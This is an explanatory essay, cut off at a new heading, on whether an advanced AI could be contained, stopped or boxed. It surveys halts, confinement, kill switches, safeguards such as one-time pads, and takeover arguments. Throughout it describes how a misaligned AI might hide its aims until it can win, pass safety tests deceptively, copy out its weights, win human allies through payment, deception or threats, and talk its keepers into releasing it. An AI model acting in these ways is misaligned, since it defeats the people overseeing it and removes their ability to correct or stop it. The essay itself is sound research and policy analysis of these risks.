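# Can an advanced AI be contained or stopped once it exists?

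## What would it mean to contain, stop or stay apart from an advanced AI?

Containing an AI means keeping its effects within limits that people have set, by whatever means. This is rarely a problem with ordinary software, because someone can close the program or unplug the computer. It becomes a serious problem with a system that can plan, copy itself to other machines and persuade people to help it. Some researchers doubt that anyone could contain a system more capable than the people trying to control it. If they are right, people can't safely build such a system first and then rely on locks, off switches or distance, so the only dependable time to act is before it exists.

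### What there is to stop

A modern AI model is a neural network, a program made of layers of simple connected units. Its abilities come from training rather than hand-written instructions. During training, the model works through billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections when the model makes mistakes. Training produces a file of numbers recording these strengths, called the model weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The first stage of training alone uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. These chips and the work they do are usually called compute.

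Copying a trained model is far easier than making one. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run it. Many developers keep the weights in data centres and let customers use the model over the internet. Others publish the weights for anyone to download, and nobody can recall an "open-weight" model after its release. Even when a developer guards the weights well, others can reproduce many of the model's abilities through distillation, which means training a second model on the outputs of a stronger one. So "the AI" that people might want to stop could be one running program, thousands of identical ones, or a file on a disk that nobody is running.

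A strong model usually runs across many machines at once, so there is no single plug to pull, as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out. In discussions of AI, a kill switch therefore means any arrangement prepared in advance for shutting a system down quickly. The companies that Axios describes are experimenting with layers of tools that detect suspicious behaviour, stop the program and cut off its resources.

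A model on its own turns an input into an output. To make an agent, developers add software that gives the model a memory, a web browser and the use of a computer, and they let it take many steps towards a goal without approving each one. A chatbot can explain how to build a website, while an agent can build it by running programs and using accounts. People therefore have less time to step in before an agent's mistake does harm.

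### Misalignment and loss of control

Superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly every field, including strategy and persuasion. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines it similarly, as "AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". Strategy and persuasion matter here because an AI's keepers would have to compete with it in those fields.

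The worry is about an advanced AI that is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Ability alone would not make a system hard to stop. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), by Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, distinguishes alignment from control. A perfectly aligned system stays controllable, but people might also control a misaligned one if the safety measures around it are good enough. Containment is meant for systems that nobody can confirm are aligned.

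An AI that pursues almost any goal over many steps will usually get further if it keeps running and keeps its resources. To work against a shutdown, it would need only enough planning skill to recognize that it will achieve nothing more once it is switched off, not malice or a fear of death.

Researchers call this theoretical argument instrumental convergence. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 experimental studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". This rating describes the quality of the evidence and does not mean that the risk is small. The systems in those studies are now a generation old.

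Loss of control is a situation in which human oversight no longer adequately constrains an AI system, and a rogue AI is the system responsible. This is close to the wording used by RAND, a US research organisation, one of many definitions compared in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a narrower definition, which adds that there is "no clear path to regaining control". That definition partly answers in advance whether people could stop a rogue AI, whereas RAND's allows for people to lose control and regain it. The *Playbook* covers both possibilities by distinguishing a "bounded" loss of control, which does great damage but which people can contain, though with difficulty, from a "strict" one, which ends in human extinction.

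People can lose control of an AI even if it never resists them. They may hand over one decision after another because they trust the system or because their competitors have done the same, until nobody understands its actions well enough to intervene. Uuk and colleagues call this the passive form of loss of control and leave it out of their review. A kill switch helps little in this case if the people in charge of it no longer see a reason to use it or no longer dare to.

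### Four strategies and what counts as success

There are four broad ways to deal with an AI that might become too capable to control, and they are easiest to tell apart by when they take effect.

The earliest option is a halt, in which governments or developers stop development before superintelligence exists, either for a fixed time or until stated conditions are met. A halt succeeds for as long as no one builds superintelligence. It is therefore a delay, and its value depends on what people do with the time. Some advocates think the delay would have to last decades.

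Confinement, also known as boxing, means running the AI in a sealed system with few or no channels to the outside while people use it. Success is harder to define here, because a perfect seal would make the AI useless. Somebody has to read its answers, and every answer affects the world. Confinement therefore works if the useful output gets out and nothing else does. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, suggests that boxing only delays the problem, since a less careful developer may meanwhile build an unconfined rival. The guide also acknowledges that this view may be too pessimistic, because a confined AI might do enough good work to help people reach a more stable position. If so, a box that held for two years and then failed could still have served its purpose.

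Opposition begins once an AI is operating outside human control. Stopping it at that point could mean slowing its spread, driving it out of the most important systems, regaining command of it, or destroying every copy. Destruction is the hardest to confirm, because the AI could start again from a single surviving copy. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. Where it is impossible, Gruetzemacher puts his hopes in resilience, which means investing now to restrict what an AI could attack. Vermeer, a researcher at RAND, has examined drastic options for fighting a rogue AI that has spread across the globe: high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, a worldwide internet shutdown and specialised AI tools.

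In isolation, some people live apart from the AI, or from a society it dominates, without trying to stop the AI. They succeed if they can go on living by their own choices while the AI continues to operate elsewhere. A remote community might manage this if the AI had no use for its land or people, but it would have little protection if the AI did.

The later a strategy acts, the more it depends on the AI's limits. A halt doesn't require a theory of how a superintelligence would behave, but everyone able to build one would have to refrain, which is a lot to ask. Opposition and isolation could proceed without that prior agreement, but they require the AI to be weak in some way or indifferent.

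### Three cases

Whether any of this would work depends heavily on the AI. The first case is a moderately capable AI on known machines, such as an agent in its developer's data centre. The operators know where the weights are and can cut the power. Their difficulties are human and organisational, because they must notice the trouble in time, have the authority to act, and accept the consequences of an outage.

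Stopping an AI that is spread over many machines is a different problem from stopping one in a known data centre, even if the AI is no smarter. Copies may be running on rented or hijacked computers in dozens of countries, and somebody has to find them all. Open-weight models are already spread over many machines without having gone rogue. An agent could also move from known machines to unknown ones by copying its weights out of the data centre, which would not make it any more capable.

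Location matters less with a superintelligence. It might foresee the countermeasures, hide the signs that would prompt anyone to use them, or persuade the operators that they are unnecessary. People could find it hard to stop even if it ran in a single building and they knew where that was.

Much of the disagreement about containment comes from people arguing about different cases. The science writer Brian Clegg, in a review quoted in *Superintelligence 13*, thought Bostrom had given too little attention to pulling the plug by hand, if necessary by shutting down the power station. The technology writer Kevin Kelly expected engineers to reprogram any AI whose decisions people disliked. Both ideas are sensible for a moderately capable AI on known machines. The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge was thinking of superintelligence in 1993 when he called confinement "intrinsically impractical".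 *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, reproduces his thought experiment, in which you are locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than you do and who listen to your advice. One day of their time would give you more than 2,700 years to plan what to tell them. This is a strong argument about superintelligence, at least if the speed gap is anything like that large, but it gives no reason to think that a company could not switch off an ordinary coding agent.

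Definitions of loss of control show the same confusion. Stix and colleagues found that some authors use the term only for superintelligence, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". Two people can therefore agree on every fact about today's agents and still disagree about whether people could stop "an advanced AI".

### From Turing's off switch to Bostrom's two kinds of control

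The idea of restraining machines is older than the electronic computer. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, who feared that machines would one day rule the world, proposed stopping them by destroying every one.

Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, discussed switching off thinking machines in a BBC talk on 15 May 1951 (*A Transcript of Turing's Lecture*, 1951). He said that even if people could keep the machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", they should still feel greatly humbled as a species. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, treats the passage as an early warning about superintelligence, though Turing was granting, at least for the sake of argument, that the switch would work. Elsewhere in 1951, Turing said that people should at some stage expect the machines "to take control". It is not clear how literally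 he meant this. *Irony with a Point*, a study of his views on intelligent machines, places the remark alongside his teasing of intellectuals who were afraid of losing their jobs.

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, returned to the subject for decades. Good (1962) thought it desirable to eventually have only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. In his best-known paper, published in 1965, he argued that an "ultraintelligent" machine could design still better machines, so that an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind, and the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make. As Barrat notes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, people who quote this last claim often omit its condition, that the machine be "docile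 enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

By 1970 Good no longer thought an off switch would be enough. In a passage that lukeprog reprints, he wrote that the machine could recommend its own operators, advise that they receive good pay, and select older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. At each step the machine gets its way through advice that people accept, without having to use force. Good concluded that people should attend to the machine's motivation. His 1965 paper had opened with the claim that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, but by 1998 he suspected that "survival" should be changed to "extinction". According to Barrat, his reason was that international competition would keep people from preventing a takeover.

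In his book, Bostrom turned Good's contrast between the switch and the motivation into a standard division between capability control and motivation selection. Capability control limits what an AI can do. Its methods include boxing, "stunting" (deliberately weakening the system), incentives for good behaviour, and tripwires that shut the system down if it crosses some boundary. Motivation selection works on the AI's goals. John Danaher, who summarised the argument for the IEET, an institute for the ethics of technology, explains that developers would need to have either kind in place before the AI became superintelligent, because afterwards it could hold a decisive advantage and there might be no way left to constrain it.

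Confinement and a kill switch fit neatly under capability control, but opposition by outsiders, isolation and an international halt do not, because Bostrom's division is about a developer and the developer's own AI. A political scientist who commented on *Superintelligence 13* objected to how often the other participants wrote "we", on the grounds that politics always includes a "them", some of whom will be less careful.

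### How capable AI is in December 2026

No one has yet built a superintelligence, but AI agents now do enough research to speed up AI development. The independent evaluator METR reported on 5 November 2026 that models inside the developer Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as in late 2025, mostly because of extensive use of agents. During tests, agents have also broken into outside companies' systems, in one case through a previously unknown software flaw, according to the office of US Rep. Lieu. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. On that forecast, people may have little more than a year to choose a halt or prepare the alternatives.

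## Why might a superintelligence defeat attempts to stop it, and what would limit it?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are among the most confident that people would lose a conflict with a superintelligence. They compare it to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. Chapter 6 of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has the title "We'd Lose", although the book's website, in *Resources for Chapter 6*, calls countering or containing such an AI merely "a dicey affair". Their case builds on older ones by Bostrom and others. It comes down to five premises:

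1. A superintelligence would foresee the countermeasures people might take and plan around them.
2. It would hide its aims until it could win.
3. It would think fast and run in many copies.
4. It would gain human allies, money and computers of its own.
5. People would get no second try if their first attempt to control it failed.

If all five premises hold, it would be too late to stop a misaligned superintelligence once it existed. Whether it would be misaligned is a separate question. The AI could also win without every premise being true. For instance, an AI with overwhelming numbers might have no reason to hide.

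### Predicting the winner without the moves

Nobody can say in detail how a superintelligence would win, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* that people could still be confident it would get what it wanted. Their example is Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human player. You would have to play as well as Stockfish to predict its moves, but you can predict that it will beat you just by knowing that it is much better. Someone can know all the rules of chess without knowing everything that follows from them. Stockfish has worked out more of those consequences, so a move that surprises its opponent usually means the opponent has missed something.

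A player can dominate without being perfect. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* illustrates this with chess engines, which misjudge some "fortresses", blocked positions in which the weaker side can hold out indefinitely. Finding a silly mistake in an AI's reasoning would therefore not show that people could beat it.

But a chess game starts with equal armies, and a conflict with an AI might not. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the amateur player and blogger titotal tested how much this matters by playing Stockfish with some of its pieces removed. Titotal's rating of about 1100 gives a nominal chance of one in 1.3 million of beating Stockfish in an even game. When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten. Without two bishops, Stockfish won about half. When it was missing a rook, titotal needed about 50 games to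 win one.

The winning method was to avoid large blunders and exchange pieces at every chance. By the usual count, a side without its queen has 30 points of material against 39, so the other side has 30% more. Once the players have exchanged all their bishops and knights, the count is 18 against 27, a lead of 50%. The engine also has fewer pieces left to set traps with. People who caught a rogue AI early might have a similar advantage, titotal argues, because the AI would still depend on them for electricity and servers while every army in the world opposed it.

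Commenters on the forum version of the essay, *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, objected that Stockfish was the wrong engine for the test. It chooses its moves on the assumption that its opponent will reply perfectly, and playing without a queen is hopeless against such an opponent. Leela, a rival engine, has special versions for handicap games that play for the mistakes strong human players make. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), the version that gives up a rook won 39 fast games against grandmasters in the world's top 50, drew 11 and lost 9. Another version gives up its queen in return for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela odds challenges on Lichess queen for knight double knight odds* (2026) reports that strong grandmasters can beat it in fast games but average grandmasters can't.

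The rook-odds version played about 600 rating points worse when games started with 90 minutes on each clock instead of three, a gap that normally lets the stronger player score about 97%. So a clever opponent can overcome a much larger handicap than titotal's games suggest, but people do far better when they have time to think.

Chess is a poor guide to how large humanity's advantage would be. An AI could acquire new resources during the conflict, whereas a chess player can't add pieces to the board. Chess players can also see the whole board. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* illustrates the value of secrecy with a variant in which one side's pieces are hidden. An AI that could read people's messages while concealing its own position would have the hidden side's advantage.

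Even a slight edge might be enough for an AI to win if there were many contests. *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* argues that an AI would need only to make decisions a little more reliably than its opponents. If it had a 55% chance of winning each of 1,000 separate contests over customers, computers or political favours, it would have about a 99.9% chance of winning more than half of them. This assumes that the contests are independent and that no single one decides the outcome. If people could end the conflict by cutting the power to one building, an AI with a 55% chance of preventing that would still have a 45% chance of being stopped.

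### Hiding until it can win

An AI that intended to resist people would have good reason to hide it while they could still switch it off. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called the moment when such an AI stops cooperating the treacherous turn (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2014). In his scenario, the AI behaves well while it is weak, and its behaviour improves as it gets smarter. Once it is too strong for anyone to stop, it begins to pursue its own aims without warning.

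This would make people's experience misleading. For years they might see smarter AIs make fewer mistakes and do less harm, and sensibly conclude that making AIs smarter makes them safer. That would stop being true once an AI was smart enough to defeat attempts to stop it, and greater intelligence would then make it more dangerous.

Safety tests would have the same weakness. Suppose an aligned AI passes a certain test 99% of the time and a patient misaligned one passes it 98% of the time. If the inspectors initially think the two are equally likely, a pass raises their estimate that the AI is aligned from 50% to about 50.3%. They need a test that the two kinds of AI would pass at very different rates. Reading the AI's internal reasoning might provide one, but Bostrom expected an AI that knew about the inspection to try to make its thoughts look innocent too.

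An AI would find it hard to keep hiding its plans against people. It would have to work out when people were watching and keep the same aims through months of training that might change them. Much therefore depends on which abilities come first. If AIs learn to plan against people before they learn to hide it well, some will give themselves away while they are still weak. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, suggests improving the odds of catching them early by having cheap, fast models continuously read a stronger AI's memories, outputs and emails.

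Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people would act on the warning signs they found. They write in *Can we just pull the plug?* that companies have already seen AIs plan to steal their own weights, and that the companies dismissed each incident by saying that the AI was too incompetent to succeed or the test was too contrived to count. By the time operators took an escape seriously, the AI could have copies running on computers that nobody would turn off. Since this objection is about how companies behave, a company could in principle answer it by deciding beforehand which findings would make it stop.

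### Speed and numbers

The switches in a computer chip flip far faster than neurons in the brain fire, so an AI could in principle think thousands of times faster than a person. At a thousand times human speed, it would have the equivalent of about six weeks to think during a one-hour crisis meeting.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes, that AIs might not need to be smarter than people to defeat them. He imagines an AI that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do. Training it takes far more computation than running it, so once training ends, its owner has enough chips to run a huge number of copies.

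He assumes that training an AI takes 10^30 operations and running it takes 10^14 operations per second. The computing power used for training could therefore run the AI for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, which is enough to run several hundred million copies for a year each. That many copies would be more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. If the copies earned money and rented more computers, there could soon be billions of them.

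The estimate is only as reliable as its two inputs, which Karnofsky took from a forecasting report and adjusted for an arrival around 2036. There would be about 30 million copies if each needed ten times as much computation, and about 3 billion if training took ten times as much. Even 30 million copies would make a very large organisation, so the exact number matters less than who controls the chips. The owner might run a thousand copies and use the rest of its computers for something else.

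Many copies of an AI can fit years of running time into days by working in parallel. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, had about 10,000 agents running at once and reached the solution about 88 hours after the first agents started. Multiplying the two figures gives 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of running time for a single agent.

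That century is a rough figure and probably too high, since OpenAI moved agents onto the problem from other problems part-way through. It is also not equivalent to a century of human work. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), or roughly 150,000 per agent-hour, which is many times faster than anyone types. But thousands of agents exploring the same problem must have repeated one another's work and followed many dead ends. Agent-hours don't measure difficulty either. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem, about the Euler equations, in about 50 hours, or about 5,000 agent-hours.

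The example does show that one company can assemble a very large group of agents within days, and that the agents can divide up a hard problem and share their findings. The agents in this case sent 2.7 million messages, about 270 each. The price was modest for a large company. OpenAI executives put it in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the about 300 billion tokens used for all the problems OpenAI attempted would cost $15 million at the public prices of another OpenAI model, though he did not know what the internal model cost to run.

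OpenAI's mathematics effort is weaker evidence about a conflict between AIs and people. Mathematics needs no laboratory, and a computer can check a proof. Nobody was trying to stop the agents. OpenAI's staff chose the problem, redirected the agents and passed useful ideas between groups, and the company could turn off the computers the agents ran on. Karnofsky's scenario also involves about 30,000 times as many copies, all working together against their owners.

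### Allies, resources and a second try

The main objection to Karnofsky's argument is that people could turn off the computers, and he agrees that this would make an AI's task harder. In his scenario, the AIs need at least one "AI headquarters", a place with servers that people can't or won't shut down. They could use payment, deception or threats to get people to rent one for them, so that it was legally human property. Or they could take over a company's servers while appearing to do the company's work. A headquarters with enough human allies and weapons might be safe, as many small countries are, because the losses from attacking it would be too great. Relatively small Spanish forces similarly relied on local allies to conquer the Aztecs and Incas.

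People might give AIs most of the power they would need to resist being stopped, without being tricked into it. If AIs are profitable, companies will put them in charge of factories, trading and perhaps weapons, and the AIs could behave well for years. Karnofsky compares the result to a revolution, in which people don't attack the government until they see that enough others will join them to have a chance of winning. There would be some warning signs, but the change from peace to fighting could be quick.

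Using AI sparingly would not remove the danger, because running only a few human-level AIs would leave most of the world's computers free for an escaped AI to rent or hijack. The researcher Carl Shulman describes this situation as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". People would have to secure the spare computers as well as the AI.

Rival AIs are a more promising obstacle. Kraus points out that by the time a superintelligence appeared, there could be billions of other capable agents, many of which might help people stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody would know how to keep those agents on humanity's side, and that they might cooperate with one another instead. Stopping a superintelligence this way therefore depends on alignment again, though the agents would not have to be perfectly aligned, only aligned well enough to report a conspiracy rather than join it.

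The claim that developers would get no second try rests on a comparison with space probes. Engineers can test a probe on Earth, but some faults appear only in deep space, where nobody can repair them. Likewise, developers can safely test only an AI that is too weak to defeat them. Methods that worked on that AI might fail on one strong enough to defeat them.

Kraus questions whether the line between the two would be so sharp. If ability rises gradually, there may be many AIs that can do serious damage but can't win, and people would learn something from each failure. This reply is strong as long as progress is gradual and someone detects the failures, but much weaker if an AI improves greatly within a few weeks, or if it waits because a failed attempt would alert people.

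### Limits on any attacker

Security engineers have long built defences against opponents cleverer than themselves by relying on problems that cleverness alone can't solve. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater summarise a 2025 RAND report that applies this approach to superintelligence. They present the idea as a hypothesis and accept that perfect containment may never exist.

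Some researchers look for safeguards in the limits set by computational complexity, information theory and physics. Computational complexity is the study of how many steps a problem requires, and some problems appear to require more than any computer could ever perform. Information theory limits what anyone can learn from a given piece of data, and physics limits what an attacker can do to objects it can't reach. A safeguard that rests on one of these limits does not depend on the defender being smarter than the AI.

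Their example uses Alice and Bob, the customary names in cryptography for two people who want to communicate privately. An AI called AIvan wants to read their message. At first Alice and Bob encrypt it and keep the key on an ordinary computer. The story then grants AIvan more and more ability, and they add a defence each time:

1. AIvan can find keys stored on connected computers, so they move the key offline.
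2. Offline equipment can still leak radio signals, so they put it inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks them.
3. AIvan might break ordinary encryption with a quantum computer, so they change to "post-quantum" methods, which mathematicians have designed to resist one.
4. AIvan might discover entirely new mathematics or physics, so they use a one-time pad, a list of truly random numbers as long as the message.

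The last two steps differ in whether a shortcut could exist. A typical modern encryption key has 128 binary digits, which allows about 3.4 × 10^38 possible keys. A computer that tested a billion billion keys per second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. But this protects Alice and Bob only if there is no shortcut, and cryptographers trust such methods mainly because nobody has found one. An AI that can solve Navier–Stokes might find one, but no shortcut exists for a one-time pad.

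### Why intelligence can't break a one-time pad

Suppose Alice wants to tell Bob to cut the power to a data centre at 21:50. She writes the time as 2150. They have already met in person and agreed on a random key, 7384. Alice adds each digit of the key to the matching digit of the time and keeps only the last digit of each sum, so 5 + 8 = 13 becomes 3.

| | First digit | Second digit | Third digit | Fourth digit |
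|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Key | 7 | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| Sent | 9 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Bob subtracts the key and gets 2150 back. AIvan intercepts 9434 and can try all 10,000 possible keys in an instant, but this only produces a list of all 10,000 possible messages. If the key were 9834, the message would be 0600, and if it were 8204, the message would be 1230. Alice was equally likely to have used any of the keys, so AIvan can't tell from the intercepted digits which message she sent.

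We can show this exactly with Bayes' rule. If *m* is the message and *c* is the intercepted digits, then P(*m* | *c*) = P(*c* | *m*) × P(*m*) / P(*c*). For any message, exactly one key in 10,000 produces 9434, so P(*c* | *m*) is 1/10,000, and so is P(*c*). These cancel, leaving P(*m* | *c*) = P(*m*). If AIvan already thought there was a 30% chance of a shutdown at 21:50, it still thinks so after the interception. More intelligence would not help, because the intercepted digits contain no information about the message.

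The proof that a one-time pad is perfectly secret holds only if the key is random, secret, as long as the message and never reused. One-time pads failed during the Second World War despite this proof, according to *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy*. In the best-known case, the Soviet Union issued some pages of its pads twice, which let American codebreakers read part of its secret traffic.

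The numbers above show why reusing a key breaks the encryption. If Alice used 7384 again to send 0600, AIvan would intercept 7984. Subtracting this from 9434, digit by digit, cancels the key and leaves 2550, the difference between the two messages. If AIvan could guess either message, it could then work out the other.

AIvan could also attack without learning the key. If it changed the second digit in transit, Bob would receive 9534, decode it as 2250 and cut the power an hour late. Alice and Bob can detect such changes with a check code, but this uses up more secret digits. AIvan could also block the message, spy on the screen where Alice typed it, tamper with the device that made the random numbers, or persuade Alice or Bob to reveal the key.

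Vermeer and Heitzenrater accept that people are a weak point. They recommend splitting secrets and requiring several people to approve a step, so that AIvan would have to win over all of them and one would be more likely to report it. Every layer is meant to make the attack take more time and resources and to make it more likely to be noticed.

### From one message to a whole society

Critics of the RAND hypothesis reply that many of the safeguards it relies on have already failed against human attackers. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, crossed an "air gap" to reach machines with no connection to the internet. A Faraday cage doesn't help if someone carries information out of it. Limiting how much data can leave a system may not help either, since a short message can do great harm. The critics argue that if humans could beat these defences, nobody should expect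 them to hold against a superintelligence by default.

The objection applies to the equipment but not to the mathematics. Stuxnet got through because of gaps in the isolation, not because it overcame a law of physics, and people can reduce such gaps with effort. But protecting a society takes much more effort than protecting Alice and Bob's one message. A society has power stations, water supplies, laboratories, weapons and an increasing number of cars that an attacker could control remotely. Hardening all of these could take years of repeated checking, and the AI might improve faster than that. An AI that invented a new weapon could also bypass the protected systems.

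The critics still want people to try, because defences at the target, unlike confinement in the developer's data centre, apply no matter who built the AI. A hardened laboratory would be safer from a rogue AI, a criminal with an open-weight model and a hostile government. They suggest giving fewer people access to dangerous weapons and infrastructure, requiring an attacker to convince more people in succession, and tracking how good AIs are becoming at persuasion and hacking. These measures would be useful even if they did not stop a superintelligence, but leaders would have to take the danger seriously enough to fund them.

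### Chaos and slow experiments

Some things may be impossible to predict, however intelligent the observer. *Superintelligence is not omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) bases this argument on chaos theory, which studies systems in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. Weather is the standard example, since detailed forecasts more than about ten days ahead are worse than guesses based on the local historical climate.

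Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every day. Measuring the starting conditions 1,000 times more precisely would extend the forecast by only ten days, because ten doublings multiply the error by 1,024. Another ten days would require another thousandfold improvement. No measurement is perfectly precise, so even a superintelligence would soon reach a limit on how far ahead it could forecast. Heninger and Johnson think some human behaviour is probably unpredictable for the same reason, which would make long-term manipulation harder.

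Commenters replied that getting your way does not require a forecast. A good pinball player can't predict the ball's path for the next minute but can keep it within reach of the flippers. An AI could likewise watch what people do and correct its plan as it goes. This answers much of the objection, but the AI would have to keep observing and acting, so cutting it off from its targets for a while would damage its plan more than if it could foresee everything from the start.

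Physical experiments impose another delay. A million AIs could design a rocket very quickly, but someone would still have to build and test it. The newsletter Understanding AI gives this as a reason to expect slower progress in the physical world than in software. Kraus likewise doubts that an AI could quickly invent the microscopic self-replicating factories in Yudkowsky and Soares's takeover story. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence would run advanced simulations, learn far more from existing data, design its machines to work despite remaining uncertainties, and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories.

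These methods would shorten the delay by an unknown amount, and the delay matters only for plans that need new technology. An AI could hack computers, earn money or recruit people with existing tools, and the early stages of Karnofsky's scenario require little else. Slow experiments are therefore a better reason to expect some time between an escape and humanity's final defeat than to expect the AI to fail.

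### One gap or one mistake

Defenders have to protect every way in, because an attacker needs only one. Suppose a society has 100 independent systems, any of which would give a rogue AI what it needs, and each is 99% likely to withstand an attack. The chance that at least one fails is about 63%. Much of the pessimism about containment rests on this arithmetic. omid-sar's *The AGI Safety Playbook Is Broken* rejects the idea of giving everyone powerful AI and investing heavily in defence for the same reason.

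The advantage shifts to people when the AI has to hide, because they need to notice it only once. If a takeover requires ten steps, and the AI has a 90% chance of completing each one unnoticed, its chance of completing all ten unnoticed is about 35%. But noticing helps only if people understand what they have seen and can still act on it. People therefore have the advantage early on, while the AI is vulnerable and depends on secrecy, but it passes to the AI once it no longer needs to hide.

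Both calculations treat the chances as independent, which they probably aren't. A single flaw in widely used software could open many systems to attack at once, and a single discovery could expose all ten steps of a plan. Defenders therefore gain more from different kinds of protection, watched by different people, than from more copies of the same one.

### Where the argument applies

The five premises describe a superintelligence. The table compares how well each one holds for the three cases.

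| Premise | Moderately capable AI on known machines | AI spread over many machines | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| It foresees countermeasures | Only obvious ones | Only obvious ones, if it is no smarter | Very likely |
| It hides until it can win | Possible, but it may slip | It mainly needs to hide its locations | Likely if it is misaligned |
| It is fast and has many copies | Yes, on computers that others control | Yes, within the compute it can get | Yes |
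| It gains allies and resources | Mostly what its operators allow | It already has some | Likely if it has time |
| People get no second try | Usually false | Depends on the damage | Plausible but unproven |

The argument mostly fails for a moderately capable AI running on known machines. AI already has the advantages of speed and numbers, as the Navier–Stokes work shows, but they are of little use against operators who can cut the power and try again.

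Spreading to many machines gives an AI more resources but not foresight. People could study its behavior, recover from a failed attempt to remove it and improve their methods. Karnofsky's argument is the most worrying here because it doesn't rely on superhuman ability. But the AI would need enough computers to run a vast number of copies, so denying it compute might work better than trying to outwit it.

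The first four premises are all plausible for a superintelligence, and they reinforce one another. Better foresight makes hiding easier, and hiding gives it time to gain allies. It still could not decrypt a message protected by a properly used one-time pad or forecast the weather a year ahead, and at first it would depend on chips and electricity that people supply. Whether those limits would be enough to stop it depends largely on when people discovered the danger. In the first days, it might be like a chess engine playing without its queen, skilled but short of resources. After a year of secret work, it could have found substitutes for much of what it lacked.

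## Can a superintelligence be kept in a sealed system?

Confining an AI is meant to keep it as weak as it is in its first days, without money, allies or spare computers. If confinement worked, people could use a misaligned superintelligence without having to fight it.

In 1973 the computer scientist Butler Lampson asked how someone could run an untrusted program and be sure that it passed information only to the person who had called it. Roman Yampolskiy applies Lampson's analysis to AI in *The AI containment problem*. A program can communicate through legitimate channels, which its designers built for that purpose, such as a text screen. It could also use covert channels, which the designers never intended. For example, a program that controls a cooling fan could use the fan to send signals.

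Engineers can close covert channels as they find them, though they may not find them all. But an AI is useless without a legitimate output channel, so even the best sealed system has to let some information out.

### Why Chalmers gave up on a leakproof system

In 2009 the philosopher David Chalmers was fairly hopeful about confinement. According to a blogger's report of one of his talks, *the leakproof singularity* (2009), he proposed evolving AIs inside simulated worlds that people would create and monitor, so that even an intelligence explosion could happen there with its effects under control. One of his rules was "no red pills", after the pill that frees people from a simulated world in the film *The Matrix*.

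By 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers had concluded that a leakproof system was impossible, or at least pointless. People have no use for an AI in a simulated world unless they can observe it, and anything they observe is information that has leaked out. They will presumably also have some way of giving the AI more access, since many of its benefits would depend on that. The AI could therefore try to persuade its keepers to let it out, without having to break out, by telling them about the diseases it would cure and the people who would die while they hesitated.

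Forbidding conversation would not be enough, because an AI that had read human writing could work out how its watchers think and then behave in whatever way would lead them to release it. Chalmers therefore wanted to stop information from getting in as well. The AI should learn nothing about people, and its world should contain as few hints as possible that anyone had designed it. Even so, he thought a system far beyond human intelligence would almost certainly get out if it wanted to.

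Developers have since given up the second half of this protection by training today's leading models on enormous collections of human writing, which Chalmers wanted to withhold.

Chalmers's argument shows that any useful box leaks, but not that every leak is large enough for an AI to escape through. On that question, he relied on a guess about how persuasive a superintelligence could be. He was more optimistic about AIs only somewhat smarter than people. He expected at least an initial period in which people could study them, slow them down or leave them in isolation, and he still recommended building the first ones in virtual worlds.

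### An AI that only answers questions

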